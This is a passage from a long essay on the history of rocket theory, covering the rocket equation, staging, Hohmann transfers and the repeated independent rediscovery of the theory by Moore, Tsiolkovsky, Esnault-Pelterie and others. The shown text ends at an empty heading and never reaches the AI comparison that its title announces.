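# Rocket theory and amateur rocketry from Tsiolkovsky to the late 1930s, and what the delay suggests about theories of general AI

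## Rockets before 1903 and what spaceflight asks of them

Astronautics, the theory and practice of flight beyond the atmosphere, depends on the rocket, a vehicle that moves by throwing part of its own mass backwards. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published a correct mathematical account of how a rocket could leave the Earth. Fifty-four years later, on 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In between, several people independently worked out the same theory, inventors and amateur clubs tried to put it into practice with very little money, and armies eventually took over the work.

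The main dates, with a few from before 1903, are these:

- 1865: Jules Verne publishes the novel *From the Earth to the Moon*.
- 1881: Nikolai Kibalchich, a Russian revolutionary awaiting execution, sketches a flying platform driven by gunpowder.
- 1891: The Berlin inventor Hermann Ganswindt lectures on a spaceship driven by dynamite cartridges.
- 1903: Tsiolkovsky publishes his theory of rocket flight into space.
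- 1919: Robert Goddard, an American physicist, publishes *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*.
- 1923: Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking physicist from Transylvania, publishes *The Rocket into Planetary Space*.
- 1926: Goddard flies the first liquid-fuelled rocket, to a height of 41 feet (12.5 metres).
- 1927: German enthusiasts found the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR), the Society for Space Travel.
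- 1933: Soviet volunteers launch their country's first liquid-fuelled rocket.
- 1942: The German army's V-2 missile makes its first successful flight.
- 1957: Sputnik reaches orbit.

### How a rocket moves

When powder burns inside a closed metal cylinder, the hot gas presses on every wall. If the cylinder has a hole in the bottom, the pressures on the side walls still cancel, but gas escapes through the hole, so nothing balances the pressure on the top and the cylinder rises. Kibalchich explained rockets this way in 1881, in a text that appears in English in Kibalchich and Kondratyuk (1965), *Pioneers of Rocket Technology*. Newton's third law of motion leads to the same result, since the rocket pushes the gas down and the gas pushes the rocket up with equal force.

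A rocket does not need outside air to produce thrust. Air slows the rocket through drag, and its pressure opposes the escaping gas, so the same engine pushes harder in a vacuum than at sea level. Few people understood this before the twentieth century, although Newton had published his third law of motion in 1687. William Congreve, who developed the British army's war rockets from 1804, noticed that a rocket does not recoil against its launch stand, but according to Winter (2014), in *Congreve Rockets in the War of 1812*, he seems to have had no idea why it flew.

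Suppose a rocket weighs 4 kilograms at ignition, including 1 kilogram of gunpowder. The gunpowder is its propellant, meaning the fuel together with the oxidizer, the substance that supplies oxygen for burning. Gunpowder contains both, since its saltpetre gives off oxygen when heated. A liquid-fuelled rocket carries them in separate tanks. Both kinds of rocket carry their own oxygen, which is another reason they can work where there is no air.

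Exhaust velocity is the speed at which the gas leaves, relative to the rocket. Goddard later measured it at about 1,000 feet (300 metres) per second for an ordinary powder rocket. Thrust is the force the gas exerts on the rocket, and it equals the exhaust velocity multiplied by the mass of gas leaving each second. If the example rocket burns half a kilogram of powder a second, its thrust is 0.5 × 300 = 150 newtons, enough to hold up about 15 kilograms. The rocket weighs 4 kilograms, so it shoots upward, and its powder runs out after two seconds.

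Mass ratio is the mass at ignition divided by the mass when the propellant is spent, here 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33. Delta-v is the total change of speed the rocket can give itself, ignoring losses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket equation, which is central to Tsiolkovsky's paper, gives delta-v from the exhaust velocity and the mass ratio alone. For this rocket, it is about 86 metres per second.

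### The speeds required

Reaching space and staying there are different problems. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. Near the Earth's surface, a body falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the surface drops 4.9 metres below a level line over 7.9 kilometres. So a body travelling sideways at 7.9 kilometres per second, above the air, never gets closer to the ground.

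The circular speed at the Earth's surface is √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and R is the radius of the Earth (about 6,370 kilometres). To escape the Earth from the surface, a body needs √(2gR), about 1.41 times as much, or 11.2 kilometres per second. A launch to orbit needs a delta-v well above 7.9 kilometres per second because gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up.

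Nearly all the energy needed to reach orbit goes into speed. Raising a kilogram 200 kilometres takes about 2 million joules, while giving it orbital speed takes about 31 million.

Nineteenth-century rockets were far too slow for spaceflight. The best were those of the English inventor William Hale, who replaced the long guiding stick of Congreve's rockets with spin, produced by letting some of the exhaust escape at an angle. Phillips (2000), in *The Hale Rocket and Rocket Launcher*, cites maximum ranges of 1,760 yards for the 6-pound model and 2,200 yards for the 16-pound one from the United States Army's 1850 ordnance manual, and estimates a speed of about 293 feet (89 metres) per second from ranges and flight times. In a navy trial in Washington in 1858, a Hale rocket travelled 3,000 yards (2.7 kilometres). Without air resistance, a projectile needs only about 165 metres per second to go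 that far. Orbital speed is almost fifty times greater, and because energy increases with the square of speed, each kilogram in orbit has more than two thousand times the kinetic energy.

Rockets built for height did no better. An old account of firework making, Chest of Books' *Rockets Part 2*, reports trials in which especially powerful rockets rose about 1,200 feet on average and one reached almost 2,000 feet. Goddard found that the ships' Coston signal rocket had a range of a quarter of a mile.

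By then soldiers were giving up the rocket. Gunmakers had learned to cut spiral grooves into cannon bores, which spun the shell and made it fly straight, and no rocket could match that accuracy. Most European armies had disbanded their rocket brigades by 1870, according to *The Rocket Pioneers*, a popular history. Rockets still carried lines to ships in distress and announced arrivals at sea, but otherwise they went back to being toys.

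After this decline, an engineer of 1890 who thought about flight would have seen the rocket as something his profession had tried and dropped, while balloons, airships and gliders were all improving. Brandau (2012) writes in *Cultivating the cosmos* that people in Germany thought of the rocket as an old technology that was loud, clumsy and imprecise.

### Why not a gun or a balloon

A balloon rises because it weighs less than the air it displaces, so it stops where the air is too thin to hold it up. In the early twentieth century, that limit was about 20 miles. The more important limit is that a balloon gains height but hardly any speed. Lifting a kilogram to 20 miles takes about one per cent of the energy needed to put it into orbit.

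A gun does deliver speed, and Verne chose one for his novel. His heroes, the members of an American gun club, cast a cannon 900 feet long in a pit in Florida and fire a shell at the Moon. In the English text that IntraText publishes, the club's president says they must give a 20,000-pound shell a speed of 12,000 yards per second. That is 10.97 kilometres per second, within 2 per cent of Earth's escape speed.

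The barrel is too short for a survivable launch. A body that starts from rest and accelerates evenly at a over a distance s reaches a speed v, where v² = 2as. With v at 10,970 metres per second and s at 274 metres, a is about 220,000 metres per second squared, or some 22,400 times the acceleration of gravity. A modern recalculation, also titled *From the Earth to the Moon*, gives much the same figure. At that acceleration, a 70-kilogram passenger would press on the floor with a force equal to the weight of more than 1,500 tonnes. Verne gives his travellers water buffers to soften the shock, but these could not have saved them.

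A longer barrel would reduce the acceleration, but a survivable one would be impractically long. To keep the acceleration to ten times gravity, near the limit of what a person lying down can bear for two minutes, the barrel would have to be about 640 kilometres long. Yuri Kondratyuk, a self-taught Russian mechanic, went through this reasoning in a manuscript that his editors tentatively date to 1918–19. He wrote that a man in an ordinary cannon shell would be "mashed to a pulp", and that an electric gun several hundred kilometres long would be ruinously expensive and leave the traveller unable to steer or return. He later suggested launching supply rockets from a gun, a tunnel about 2 kilometres long in solid rock, which would give them only the first part of their speed.

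Two more objections apply even to cargo. A shell is fastest at the muzzle, where the air is thickest, so the air slows and heats it most there. A gun on the ground also cannot put anything into orbit by itself. Whatever it fires either escapes for good or follows a closed path back to the surface, unless it gets a second push in space, which would have to come from a rocket.

A rocket avoids these problems because it carries its own propellant. It can accelerate over hundreds of kilometres, pass through the dense air while still slow, and fire again later.

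### The fiction that brought people in

Verne printed his calculations in the book, and Oberth checked them as a schoolboy and worked out that the travellers would die in the gun's barrel. Tsiolkovsky credited Verne with first turning his mind to space travel, and wrote stories of his own. Goddard is usually said to have been inspired by H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, though the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* treats this as a matter of reputation. In Germany, many later enthusiasts had read Kurd Lasswitz's novel *On Two Planets* (1897), about Martians who come to Earth.

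These are mostly the later recollections of men already known for their rockets, and a vast number of Verne's readers never built anything. Still, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because it appears in three countries among people who did not know each other. The rocket pioneers took their goal from the novels and, in Verne's case, the right speed, but not the machine. Writers generally sent their travellers into space with a gun or a device that cancelled gravity, as in Percy Greg's *Across the Zodiac* (1880). A rocket-driven spaceship appears as early as 1851, in Elbert Perce's *Gulliver Joi*, and the travellers in Verne's sequel fire rockets to change course near the Moon, but neither author seriously proposed rockets for leaving the Earth.

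### Rocket flight without a theory

Several people proposed flying by rocket before 1903. Kibalchich, who belonged to the group that killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881, wrote out his design in prison a few days before his execution. In his design, a metal cylinder, closed at the top and open at the bottom, stands on supports above a platform. Clockwork feeds it with "candles" of pressed gunpowder, and the gas from the burning candles lifts the cylinder, the platform and the flier. The flier tilts the cylinder to travel sideways, so that part of the force balances the weight and the rest drives the machine forward.

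He wrote that he had made no calculations and asked that scientists make them. Officials decided that it would be unwise to show the paper to scientists at such a time and filed it with the case. It stayed in the police archives until after the revolution of February 1917, so it influenced nobody.

A short calculation shows how much he needed one. At the exhaust velocity of an ordinary powder rocket, keeping 200 kilograms in the air takes about 6.5 kilograms of powder every second, so the machine would burn its own weight in half a minute. Kibalchich was also thinking of flight through the air. He never mentioned space, although his machine would in principle have worked there.

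His countryman Sergei Nezhdanovsky got further on paper. In notebooks of 1880 to 1884, he calculated the performance of gunpowder engines and proposed pumping two liquids, kerosene and an oxide of nitrogen, into an engine and burning them there, as liquid-fuelled rockets do. He published none of it, and historians brought the notebooks to light only in the late 1950s.

Ganswindt was the one who wanted to reach the planets. On 27 May 1891, in the concert hall of the Berlin Philharmonie, he announced that he had solved the problem of travelling to other worlds. Dynamite cartridges would explode one after another in a chamber and drive the ship by reaction. According to Brandau's account, he explained no mathematics, offered no plan or experiments, and digressed into the rebirth of human bodies on other planets, so it is easy to see why the idea went nowhere. A magazine reported in 1899 that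 by his calculations a traveller could reach Mars in about 22 hours. Even with Mars at its nearest, that would require an average speed of roughly 700 kilometres per second, some sixty times Earth's escape speed.

His critics did not understand rockets much better. In 1900 Roman Gostkowski, an engineering professor at Lemberg (now Lviv), declared the scheme impossible because reaction could not work in empty space, which is wrong. Another engineer, Ludwig Loos, replied a month later that the real trouble was that no explosive was strong enough. If Loos meant energy, he had a point. Kondratyuk later assumed about 14 million joules per kilogram for good liquid propellants, less than half of the 31 million that a kilogram in orbit has, and gunpowder holds far less. But a rocket leaves most of its propellant behind, and a large mass of burned propellant can transfer its energy to the small mass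 that remains. The rocket equation gives the ratio between these masses, and neither Ganswindt nor his critics had it.

Others had thought of using rockets for space travel before Tsiolkovsky. Ganswindt's lecture is one example, and the Scottish astronomer William Leitch had suggested the idea in 1861, adding, correctly, that rockets would work better in a vacuum. Soviet historians liked to claim that Tsiolkovsky was the first, and V. N. Sokolsky repeats this in the historical outline printed with the texts of Kibalchich and Kondratyuk. Sokolsky's claim that Tsiolkovsky turned the suggestion into a theory is better supported.

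In 1896 Alexander Fedorov published a pamphlet in St. Petersburg proposing a flying machine that would be driven by compressed gas escaping from a system of tubes and would not need the atmosphere to support it. Tsiolkovsky ordered a copy. "It seemed unclear to me (because no calculations were given)," he recalled, so he did the calculations himself and published them in 1903.

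## Staging and the routes to orbit and other planets

The rocket equation sets delta-v equal to the exhaust velocity multiplied by the natural logarithm of the mass ratio. A designer can therefore gain speed only with a faster exhaust or a larger share of propellant. Chemistry limits the exhaust velocity, and the weight of tanks and engines limits the propellant share.

### Why one rocket falls short

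A realistic exhaust velocity for kerosene burning in liquid oxygen near the ground is 2.5 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes a delta-v of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, of which about 1.5 is needed to overcome gravity and air resistance. A single-stage rocket would therefore need a mass ratio of e^(9.4 ÷ 2.5), or about 43, so its tanks, engine, hull and payload together could make up only 2.3 per cent of its mass at launch.

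Nobody in this period could build so lightly. In the V-2, the tanks, engine and hull made up about a quarter of the fuelled weight. Even if they made up only a tenth, a rocket with no payload would have a mass ratio of 10 and a delta-v of 2.5 × ln 10, or 5.8 kilometres per second. Building it bigger would not help, because the tanks grow along with the propellant.

Staging gets round this by stacking several rockets. The lowest burns first, its empty tanks and engine drop away, and the next one lights. Each stage starts at the speed the previous one reached, so their gains in speed add up.

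Now give each of three stages a mass ratio of 4, so that the whole stack weighs four times as much when a stage ignites as when its propellant runs out. Each stage adds 2.5 × ln 4, or 3.47 kilometres per second, and the three together give 10.4. If each stage's tanks and engine again weigh a tenth of that stage, a payload of one tonne needs these masses, in tonnes:

| Stage | Stack at ignition | Propellant | Tanks and engine | Left after dropping them | Total speed (km/s) |
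|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 216 | 162 | 18 | 36 | 3.5 |
| Second | 36 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Third | 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.4 |

After losses to gravity and air resistance, 10.4 kilometres per second is enough to reach orbit. But every stage adds the same 3.47 kilometres per second while multiplying the launch mass by six, so a fourth stage underneath would bring the total to 1,296 tonnes.

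A single-stage rocket with the same metal and propellant would do much worse. With 193.5 tonnes of propellant, 21.5 tonnes of structure and the same one-tonne payload, its mass ratio is 9.6 and its delta-v only 5.7 kilometres per second. At the end of the burn, its engine is pushing 21.5 tonnes of nearly empty tanks and machinery, while the staged rocket's last engine is pushing only half a tonne of them.

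### Who thought of staging

Stacked rockets are much older than the theory of spaceflight. Kazimierz Siemienowicz, an artillery officer of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, drew them in a book published in 1650. The twentieth-century pioneers added a reason to think that stacking rockets could lead to space.

Goddard was the first of them to publish the idea of staging. He filed his patent *Rocket apparatus* in October 1913 and received it on 7 July 1914. *Antedating of "Rocket" (Modern Sense)*, a posting on word history, reprints the first claim from the Patent Office's gazette. The claim covers a primary rocket with a "firing tube" that holds a secondary rocket. The secondary rocket fires when the primary has nearly used up its explosive. NASA Earth Observatory describes the design as a two- or three-stage rocket using solid fuel. A week later Goddard received a second patent, also titled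 *Rocket apparatus* (1914), in which the secondary rocket sits on the head of the primary instead of inside it. Nothing suggests that he had heard of Tsiolkovsky.

Oberth, who is said to have thought of staging as a schoolboy, published a two-stage design in 1923. Its lower stage was to burn alcohol and its upper stage liquid hydrogen, both with liquid oxygen. Hydrogen gives a faster exhaust but needs very large tanks, which would meet heavy air resistance in the lower atmosphere, so it suits a small stage that starts above the dense air. Oberth knew of Goddard by then, and in 1922 had asked him for a copy of the 1919 paper, which mentions the staging patents in passing. By Oberth's account, his own work was already well advanced when he asked. He did not yet know Tsiolkovsky's work.

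Two years later the German engineer Hohmann (1925) took the idea of shedding dead weight to its limit. In *The Attainability of Heavenly Bodies*, he imagined a rocket with no tanks or engine, only a tower of solid fuel that narrows toward the top and burns upward from its base. To send 2 tonnes away from the Earth for good, with an exhaust velocity of 2 kilometres per second, the tower would be 27 metres high and 18.7 metres across at the base, and would weigh 825 times as much as its load. An exhaust velocity of 2.5 kilometres per second cuts that ratio to 216.

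Hohmann left the fuel to "the technology of explosives", and it was the weak point of his scheme. Without a nozzle to direct it, burning gas spreads sideways and pushes far less than he assumed. In his preface he accepted Oberth's point that a faster exhaust requires nozzles and containers, and warned that his weight figures left these out. He named Goddard, Oberth and the Austrian writer Max Valier as his predecessors. He also knew Tsiolkovsky's name, but dated Tsiolkovsky's proposal to about 1890, so he can hardly have read the 1903 paper.

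Tsiolkovsky's own detailed treatment, *Cosmic Rocket Trains*, was published in 1929 and is translated in Tsiolkovsky (2006), *Selected Works*. He coupled identical rockets nose to tail like railway carriages. The front rocket fires first and pulls the rest. This puts the train in tension, which he thought easier to withstand than compression. When the front rocket has nearly run out of propellant, it uncouples, steers aside and glides back to the ground, and the next one takes over. Each rocket would be 30 metres long and hold 27 tonnes of propellant. Everything else would weigh 9 tonnes, again giving a mass ratio of 4. A train of five would start along a track several hundred kilometres long that runs up a mountain.

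A train of identical rockets loses most of the benefit of staging. The front rocket of a ten-rocket train burns 27 tonnes out of 360, a mass ratio of only 1.08. With an exhaust velocity of 3 kilometres per second, Tsiolkovsky calculated speeds of 4.2 kilometres per second for a single rocket, 7.5 for a train of five and 9.0 for a train of ten. His remedy was to give each rocket propellant in proportion to the mass it has to pull. Every rocket then adds the same speed, as in the example above, and seventeen rockets adding 1 kilometre per second each could reach all the planets.

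Tsiolkovsky proposed arranging rockets side by side only later, in a manuscript dated 1935, the year he died. In this scheme, a squadron takes off together and each rocket burns half its propellant. Half of the rockets then pump what they have left into the others and glide home, and the remaining rockets repeat this until only one is left, with full tanks. If the exhaust velocity is 4 kilometres per second and each rocket carries its empty weight in propellant, one rocket alone reaches 2.8 kilometres per second. Each doubling of the squadron adds 1.15, so a squadron of two gets its last rocket to 3.9 and a squadron of thirty-two gets it to 8.5.

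Tsiolkovsky now considered the trains and their track too expensive. He pointed out that aeroplanes already passed petrol to each other in flight as a stunt, but nobody has reached orbit by pumping propellant between rockets during the climb. Engineers kept the side-by-side layout without the pumping, and the rocket that launched Sputnik had four boosters around a central core.

By 1929 Tsiolkovsky was no longer isolated. In the introduction to *Cosmic Rocket Trains*, he discussed rocket cars and rocket aeroplanes and thanked a man named Lademann for translating and circulating his works. So he cannot claim priority for staging, although his arrangement, with the front rocket pulling, resembles neither Goddard's nor Oberth's. The case for independent invention is strongest for Goddard and for Oberth's early thinking. Nearly every rocket that has put a satellite into orbit has used some form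 of staging.

### How fast to climb

Designers also have to choose how fast a rocket climbs. It loses 9.8 metres per second of delta-v to gravity for every second of vertical flight, so a slower climb loses more. A hovering rocket burns propellant without gaining height or speed. But a rocket that climbs fast while still low wastes propellant pushing through dense air.

Oberth's rule is that a rocket should climb at the speed at which air resistance equals its weight. The reasoning takes only a few lines. At speed v, a rocket takes 1/v seconds to rise one metre, so gravity costs it g/v of delta-v for that metre. Air resistance is roughly kv², where k depends on the rocket's shape and the density of the air, and it slows a rocket of mass m by kv²/m each second, or kv/m for each metre. The total cost per metre is therefore

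g/v + kv/m.

The waste is smallest when the two terms are equal, which means that kv² = mg and the air resistance equals the weight. This best speed is also the speed at which the same rocket, with its engine off, would fall steadily through air of that density. Climbing at half or twice the best speed raises the waste by only a quarter.

A rocket's best speed rises as the air thins. At about 18 kilometres, where the air has a tenth of its sea-level density, the best speed is roughly three times the sea-level value for the same weight. The rocket should therefore start at a moderate speed and keep accelerating as it climbs.

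Goddard had approached the same problem in reverse in his 1919 paper, asking how small a rocket could be at launch if it had to lift one pound to a given height. He recognised this as a problem in the calculus of variations, which looks for the best curve instead of the best single number, but he could not solve it. So he divided the atmosphere into layers and worked out by trial which speed in each layer required the least mass at launch.

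Mathematicians still call this the Goddard problem. In the full solution, found decades later, the best air resistance is a little below the weight. It equals the weight divided by (1 + v/c), where v is the rocket's speed and c is its exhaust velocity. Oberth's rule is therefore a good approximation while the rocket moves much more slowly than its exhaust.

Hohmann's figures show the trade-off in numbers. He assumed a constant push from the engine and calculated the mass ratio needed to escape the Earth, with an exhaust velocity of 2 kilometres per second:

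| Push from the engine (m/s²) | Mass ratio without air | Mass ratio with air |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 825 | 933 |
| 100 | 342 | 468 |
| 200 | 299 | 602 |

Without air, a harder push always saves propellant. With air, 200 metres per second squared is worse than 100.

In his calculations for a crewed ship, Hohmann limited the acceleration to what the human body could stand. He reasoned that a man who jumps from a height of 2 metres and stops himself within half a metre feels about 40 metres per second squared for a fraction of a second. From this he concluded that a person could stand at most 20 to 30 metres per second squared for several minutes.

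The speed rule matters most for small rockets. As a rocket grows, its weight increases faster than its frontal area, so air resistance slows it less. Large launchers lose far more speed to gravity than to air resistance, and their designers worry about the air mainly because of its force on the structure. They also tilt the rocket over early, because orbital speed is horizontal.

### Hohmann's ellipse

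Hohmann is best known for his route between planets. He trained as a civil engineer and spent much of his career as an architect in Essen. According to the New Mexico Museum of Space History's *Walter Hohmann*, he began studying spaceflight in 1912, had calculated a planetary voyage by 1915 and waited ten years to publish. His preface also dates his original work to ten years before 1925, so he had done much of it before Goddard's 1919 paper and Oberth's book appeared.

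Flying straight outward from the Sun to Mars is impractical because a ship leaving the Earth shares the Earth's sideways motion around the Sun, about 29.8 kilometres per second. The ship would first have to cancel all of that motion, which at an exhaust velocity of 2.5 kilometres per second takes a mass ratio of about 150,000.

Hohmann's method uses the Earth's motion instead. If the Sun is at the centre of a clock face, the Earth's orbit is a circle around it, and Mars's orbit is a larger circle, about one and a half times as wide. Both planets travel anticlockwise. The ship leaves the Earth at three o'clock, firing its engine to speed up in the direction the Earth is moving. The extra speed carries it outward on an ellipse that touches the Earth's orbit at three o'clock and Mars's orbit at nine o'clock, on the far side of the Sun. When it arrives, it is moving more slowly than Mars, so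 it fires its engine again to speed up and match the planet.

The ellipse saves fuel because it touches the two circles without crossing them. At both ends, the ship is moving in the same direction as the planet, so the engine only has to change its speed. *Walter Hohmann's Roads in Space* credits him with showing that this path takes the least energy. It uses the least fuel of any path with two engine firings. In 1934 Ary Sternfeld, a Polish-born engineer working in France, found that three firings can use less when the outer orbit is more than about twelve times as wide as the inner one. For a trip from Earth to Mars, the ratio is far smaller.

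If both orbits are treated as circles in the same plane, modern distances give a flight to Mars of about 259 days. The Earth is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun and Mars 227.9 million. The long axis of the ellipse is the sum, 377.5 million, and half of that is 1.262 times the Earth's distance. By Kepler's third law, a full circuit takes 1.262^1.5 years, or about 518 days, and the ship flies half of it.

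The speeds follow from v² = GM(2/r − 1/a), where GM is the Sun's gravitational constant, r is the ship's distance from the Sun and a is half the long axis of the ship's orbit.

- Near the Earth, the ship must go from 29.8 to 32.7 kilometres per second, a change of 2.9.
- Near Mars, it must go from 21.5 to 24.1 kilometres per second, a change of 2.6.

These figures leave out the gravity of the planets. A ship needs 11.2 kilometres per second to escape from the Earth's surface. To have the 2.9 needed for Mars left over after escaping, it must start at √(11.2² + 2.9²), or about 11.6, because the energies add rather than the speeds. Reaching Mars therefore takes only about 0.4 kilometres per second more than escaping the Earth.

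This route is slow. Mars and the ship must reach the same point at the same time, so the ship has to leave when Mars is about 44 degrees ahead of the Earth, which happens every 26 months. Before returning, the crew would have to wait about 454 days for the planets to return to suitable positions, and the whole journey would last about 970 days.

Mission planners still start from this ellipse, although they usually choose somewhat different paths to allow for the tilt and shape of the planets' orbits or to save time. Operators also use it to raise communications satellites from low orbits to high ones. Darling writes in *Hohmann, Walter (1880–1945)* that NASA consulted the book when planning its first interplanetary probes. He is a secondary source, but NASA did publish an English translation of the book in 1960.

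### Braking in the air

A returning crew has to lose all the speed it gained. Hohmann calculated that braking with the engine would square the mass ratio, from 825 to 680,625, so he proposed using the atmosphere to slow the spacecraft instead.

A ship falling back from far away reaches the air at about 11.1 kilometres per second, too fast to stop on a vertical path. Hohmann's ship instead grazes the atmosphere, coming within 75 kilometres of the ground and trailing a parachute-like braking surface 2.8 metres across. The first pass slows it to 10.4 kilometres per second, so it swings out on a long ellipse and then grazes the air again. After five ellipses, it has slowed to 7.85 kilometres per second, slow enough to stay in the atmosphere. It then glides about 3,600 kilometres on wings and lands at about 49 metres per second. The descent takes 22.6 hours, nearly all of it spent on the ellipses.

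Hohmann calculated more closely and found that two ellipses would probably be enough. At the suggestion of Valier and Oberth, he also worked out a landing without any. The pilot would use the wings to pull the ship down so that it could not skip back into space, and the passengers would be pressed against the ceiling. This would take 40 minutes.

The difficulty with braking in the atmosphere was heat. Hohmann acknowledged that meteors burn up, but pointed out that they can arrive at up to 72 kilometres per second and so meet about 43 times more resistance than a returning ship would. This only partly answered the problem, because by his own figures a 2-tonne ship has to get rid of 28.8 million kilocalories. Per kilogram of ship, that is several times the energy needed to vaporise iron. If all of it became heat in the ship, the parachutes would burn and the crew would need spares. If the ship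 braked gently enough to radiate the heat away, it would have to fly about ten times around the Earth. He expected the truth to lie between these extremes and called for experiments.

Spacecraft now brake in the air on every return from orbit, but engineers solved the heating problem differently from Hohmann. They gave capsules a blunt front, which leaves most of the heat in the surrounding air, and a shield that chars and wears away. The Apollo crews came back from the Moon at about 11 kilometres per second in a single descent, and their capsules could direct their lift downward to avoid skipping back out of the atmosphere, much as Hohmann's pilot would have. His repeated grazing passes proved more useful at other planets. From 1997 NASA's Mars Global Surveyor dipped into the upper atmosphere of Mars hundreds of times to shrink its orbit, which saved propellant.

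## How the theory was ignored and worked out again

The rocket equation takes about a page of calculus, and at least six people derived it between 1810 and 1929, most of them without knowing that anyone had done so before. In order of publication they were:

| Author | When he worked it out | First publication | Language | Earlier rocket theorists he knew of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Moore | By 1810 | Article, London, 1810; book, 1813 | English | None known |
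| Konstantin Tsiolkovsky | From 1896 | Magazine article, St Petersburg, 1903 | Russian | None known |
| Robert Esnault-Pelterie | By 1912 | Physics journal, Paris, 1913 | French | Possibly Tsiolkovsky |
| Robert Goddard | 1912–13 | Monograph, Washington, dated 1919 and released in January 1920 | English | None known |
| Hermann Oberth | By 1922 | Book, Munich, 1923 | German | Goddard, at a late stage |
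| Yuri Kondratyuk | Perhaps 1918–19 | Book, Novosibirsk, 1929 | Russian | Uncertain |

### Moore and Tsiolkovsky

Moore was a mathematician at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, the town where Congreve had his rockets made. He published "Theory on the Motion of Rockets" in a London scientific journal in December 1810 and expanded it into a book in 1813. He started from Newton's third law and accounted for the rocket growing lighter as it burns. He was writing about weapons at a time when Britain was firing Congreve's rockets at Napoleon's forces, and his book ends with an essay on naval gunnery. Moore's theory lost its only likely users when armies gave up the rocket, and nothing connects him with any of the later authors.

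Tsiolkovsky's paper came out in *Scientific Review*, a general science monthly in St Petersburg, in its fifth issue of 1903. The editor, Mikhail Filippov, died a few weeks later and the magazine closed. Tsiolkovsky's continuation did not appear until 1911 and 1912, when the *Aeronautics Bulletin* printed it in instalments.

Tsiolkovsky published only in Russian, which largely explains why Western scientists knew little of him before the 1920s. Scientists in Russia also overlooked his work, partly because of his standing. He was a schoolteacher in a provincial town and had been nearly deaf since a childhood illness. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here*, his school in Vyatka suspended him, and after that he taught himself from books. He belonged to no university or laboratory where colleagues might have taken up the paper.

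The other reason was that nobody had a use for it. Tsiolkovsky wanted to burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, but chemists had first liquefied hydrogen only in 1898, in laboratory amounts, so even a reader who accepted the whole paper could not have built anything from it. The second printing, in the *Aeronautics Bulletin*, did better because its readers cared about flight. In 1915 the science journalist Yakov Perelman drew on Tsiolkovsky's ideas for a popular book about space travel.

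Tsiolkovsky did his main work on rockets before 1917, and the Soviet government took some time to see its value, though Soviet writers later claimed that the revolution had rescued him from the neglect of tsarist officials. The government gave him a pension for life in 1921, but the part of the decree that T. M. Melkumov quotes in his preface to Kibal'chich and Kondratyuk honours him as an inventor and "aviation specialist" and does not mention rockets.

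### Esnault-Pelterie's pessimism

Esnault-Pelterie had the standing that Tsiolkovsky lacked. He had an engineering degree from the Sorbonne, built aeroplanes and held the fourth pilot's licence issued in France. On 15 November 1912 he lectured to the French Physical Society on what would follow if engineers could lighten engines without limit. According to Gruntman's *From Astronautics to Cosmonautics* (2007), Esnault-Pelterie derived the rocket equation, estimated speeds and flight times for the Moon, Venus and Mars, and compared guncotton, hydrogen burning in oxygen, and radium as energy sources.

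The *Journal de Physique* printed a shortened version of the lecture in 1913. According to History of Information's *Robert Esnault-Peleterie Issues the First European Work on Theoretical Astronautics*, the editor was short of space and shocked by the talk of travelling to other worlds. Physicists could read the lecture, but anyone skimming the contents page would have seen only a title about making engines lighter. A separate 45-page printing, *Considérations sur les résultats d'un allégement indéfini des moteurs* (Esnault-Pelterie, 1913), may have given a few readers more than the journal's thirteen pages.

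His conclusions were gloomy because of the flight he had in mind. He wanted to carry people to the Moon and back in a sealed ship weighing about a tonne, with an engine that pushed so gently that the passengers would feel only a tenth heavier than on the ground. A ship that takes off this way uses ten-elevenths of its thrust to hold itself up. To escape the Earth, it has to keep pushing for about 37 minutes, until it is some 5,800 kilometres up. This takes a delta-v of about 24 kilometres per second, more than twice the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres per second.

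Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram. If all that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 5.2 kilometres per second, and the mass ratio for a delta-v of 24 kilometres per second would be about 100. That ratio covers only the escape from the Earth. Landing on the Moon, taking off again and braking on the way home would each multiply the launch mass further.

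Esnault-Pelterie put the engine's power at 414,000 horsepower. For a one-tonne ship with that gentle push, this implies an exhaust velocity of about 56 kilometres per second. At that exhaust velocity the ship could escape by burning only a third of its mass, but each kilogram of exhaust would need more than a hundred times the energy that a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen can supply.

So he turned to atomic energy and, according to Grace's Guide, proposed powering an interplanetary vehicle with 400 kilograms of radium. Radium holds roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen and oxygen, but it releases that energy over thousands of years, and nobody knew how to speed up the release. At its natural rate, 400 kilograms would produce less than 100 horsepower, and in 1912 chemists measured the world's supply in grams.

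Much of the difficulty came from the low thrust. If the thrust accelerates the rocket at about three times gravity, the lowest rate in Hohmann's later figures, escape takes a delta-v of only 13.4 kilometres per second, and the mass ratio with the ideal hydrogen exhaust drops from about 100 to 13.

Esnault-Pelterie blamed the shortened text for making him seem to disagree with Goddard, who wanted only to hit the Moon with a projectile. He later calculated that a one-way projectile would need 358.5 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that reached the Moon, less than Goddard had estimated. By January 1928 he was telling readers that people would certainly fly to the Moon one day. Press Association's *Flight to the Moon* reports that he estimated the journey at 49 hours and still left open whether gases or atomic particles would drive the ship.

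It is unclear whether Esnault-Pelterie knew of Tsiolkovsky in 1912. He also gave his lecture in St Petersburg that year, while the *Aeronautics Bulletin* was still printing Tsiolkovsky's instalments. History of Information suggests that Russians would hardly have invited a man who had published so little unless he was already in touch with them about spaceflight. This argument is weak, because he was famous for his aeroplanes and could have been invited for that reason. He first credited Tsiolkovsky in print in 1930. A legend that the two men debated space travel in front of the Tsar is false, and both of them denied it, according to Zak's *Baby steps*.

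### Goddard's flash on the Moon

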